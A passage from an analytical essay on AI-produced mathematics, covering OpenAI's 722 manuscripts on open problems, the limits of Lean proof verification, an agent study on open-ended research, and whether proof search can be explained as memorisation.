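By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

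### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive kind of chatbot reasoning. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

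About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. The rest have to be checked by reading the arguments. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as expecting most of the results to be correct or fixable, though some proofs might contain serious errors.

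The table gives the status of four prominent claims. It draws on Leech and colleagues and on Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*. That survey recorded which results had Lean proofs but did not run the proofs.

| Claim | Lean proof of the main result |
|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Yes, with a separate check outside OpenAI |
| Five colours are too few to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ | Yes |
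| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 steps | Yes |
| No method can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No, and it relies on two other unconfirmed results |

The first result is a limit on how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it is not typical of the release, because OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure and people edited the written version.

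The manuscripts do not provide a reliable success rate. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, and OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised, which would have let it pick questions that suit the methods it knows.

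OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. The claim cannot be used as evidence about the model's abilities until others can read the proof.

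### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but not that this statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mistakes in translating statements into Lean are common. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 statements and reviewed them by hand, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Formal Conjectures, the library that supplied 50 of Epoch AI's 68 statements, has had 511 such corrections in a collection of 3,604 statements.

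People can check a statement much more easily than a proof. The statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. But as of 10 October, they knew of nobody who had confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September. In one place, the accompanying paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say the written argument still needs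 ordinary review. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A correct proof in either form is enough to test the lookup-table account. About 156 of the 372 problems have Lean proofs of their main results. Even if nine tenths of these turned out to have a faulty statement or an overlooked earlier solution, about 15 previously unsolved problems would remain.

### A case where the agents failed

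Mathematics suits AI systems because a computer can check the answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research, which has no such check, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two submissions then judged the results.

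The agents completed all the engineering, including writing code and running experiments, without help, but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both results. This fits Cunningham's claim, since the engineering consisted of common tasks and the research questions were new.

Two papers are a small sample, though, and the agents used models older than Astra. The judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study doesn't show how other researchers would have done in six days, so the failure may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as their novelty.

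### Familiar steps and search

A defender of the account can best reply that new problems are made of old parts. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* already accepts that a model can do a rare task that splits into common ones, and every proof splits into steps. On this view, the model has stored many standard moves. It tries a few, checks which ones work and continues from those, using software for the calculations. Only the arrangement of the steps would be new.

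Xie's survey supports part of this reply. It covers 38 of the 372 groups of results, and one recurring pattern is that a known theorem is applied in a new setting. For example, a manuscript on Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra, uses a 1983 theorem about functions that have no approximate fixed points. Another manuscript, about fast-moving charged particles, uses an idea related to work that the model's reasoning summary cites six times but the manuscript never mentions.

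The survey also classifies many devices in the proofs as new, but its definition allows a device to be new even if all its parts are classical. Its judgements are provisional because an AI did the initial reading and the searches for earlier work were incomplete.

Even if every step in a proof is familiar, that does not explain how the model chooses which step to take. If a proof takes 30 steps and there are ten familiar moves to choose from at each, there are 10^30 possible sequences. If a checker could tell after each step whether the model was on the right path, finding the proof would take at most 30 × 10 = 300 trials. But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, and a valid step may not bring the model any closer to a complete proof.

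Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the average result used between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even if the model could test a whole sequence with a single token, 20 million tokens would be enough to test every sequence of seven steps but not every sequence of eight. Blind search therefore cannot find a long proof with that many tokens, so the model has to be good at picking promising steps. Astra also solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, which suggests more than luck.

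Stored examples may well help a model choose a move. From thousands of proofs, it could learn which moves tend to work in which situations, and a defender of the memorisation account could call this interpolation between remembered proofs. But the right move also depends on what the model established a few steps earlier about a problem nobody had solved. It has to carry those results forward and use them, much as the man with Levesque's Book B keeps a running total that is not in his table.

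Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 shows the same mixture. In a separate setup that let it write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Route-finding programs are common in training data, but Astra had to learn the rules of this maze by playing. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so these results don't show how much of the computation the model could have done alone.

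Saving Cunningham's behavioural claim with this reply therefore means giving up the idea that models only look things up. A system that selects steps, uses their results and corrects its errors is computing, however many of its steps come from memory.

Defenders can still test the behavioural claim on new problems if they say in advance which ones need only common methods. For example, they could rank the open Erdős problems by how common the necessary methods seem. If models then solved problems near the top of the list much more often than equally difficult ones near the bottom, defenders would have used the claim to correctly predict performance on new problems.
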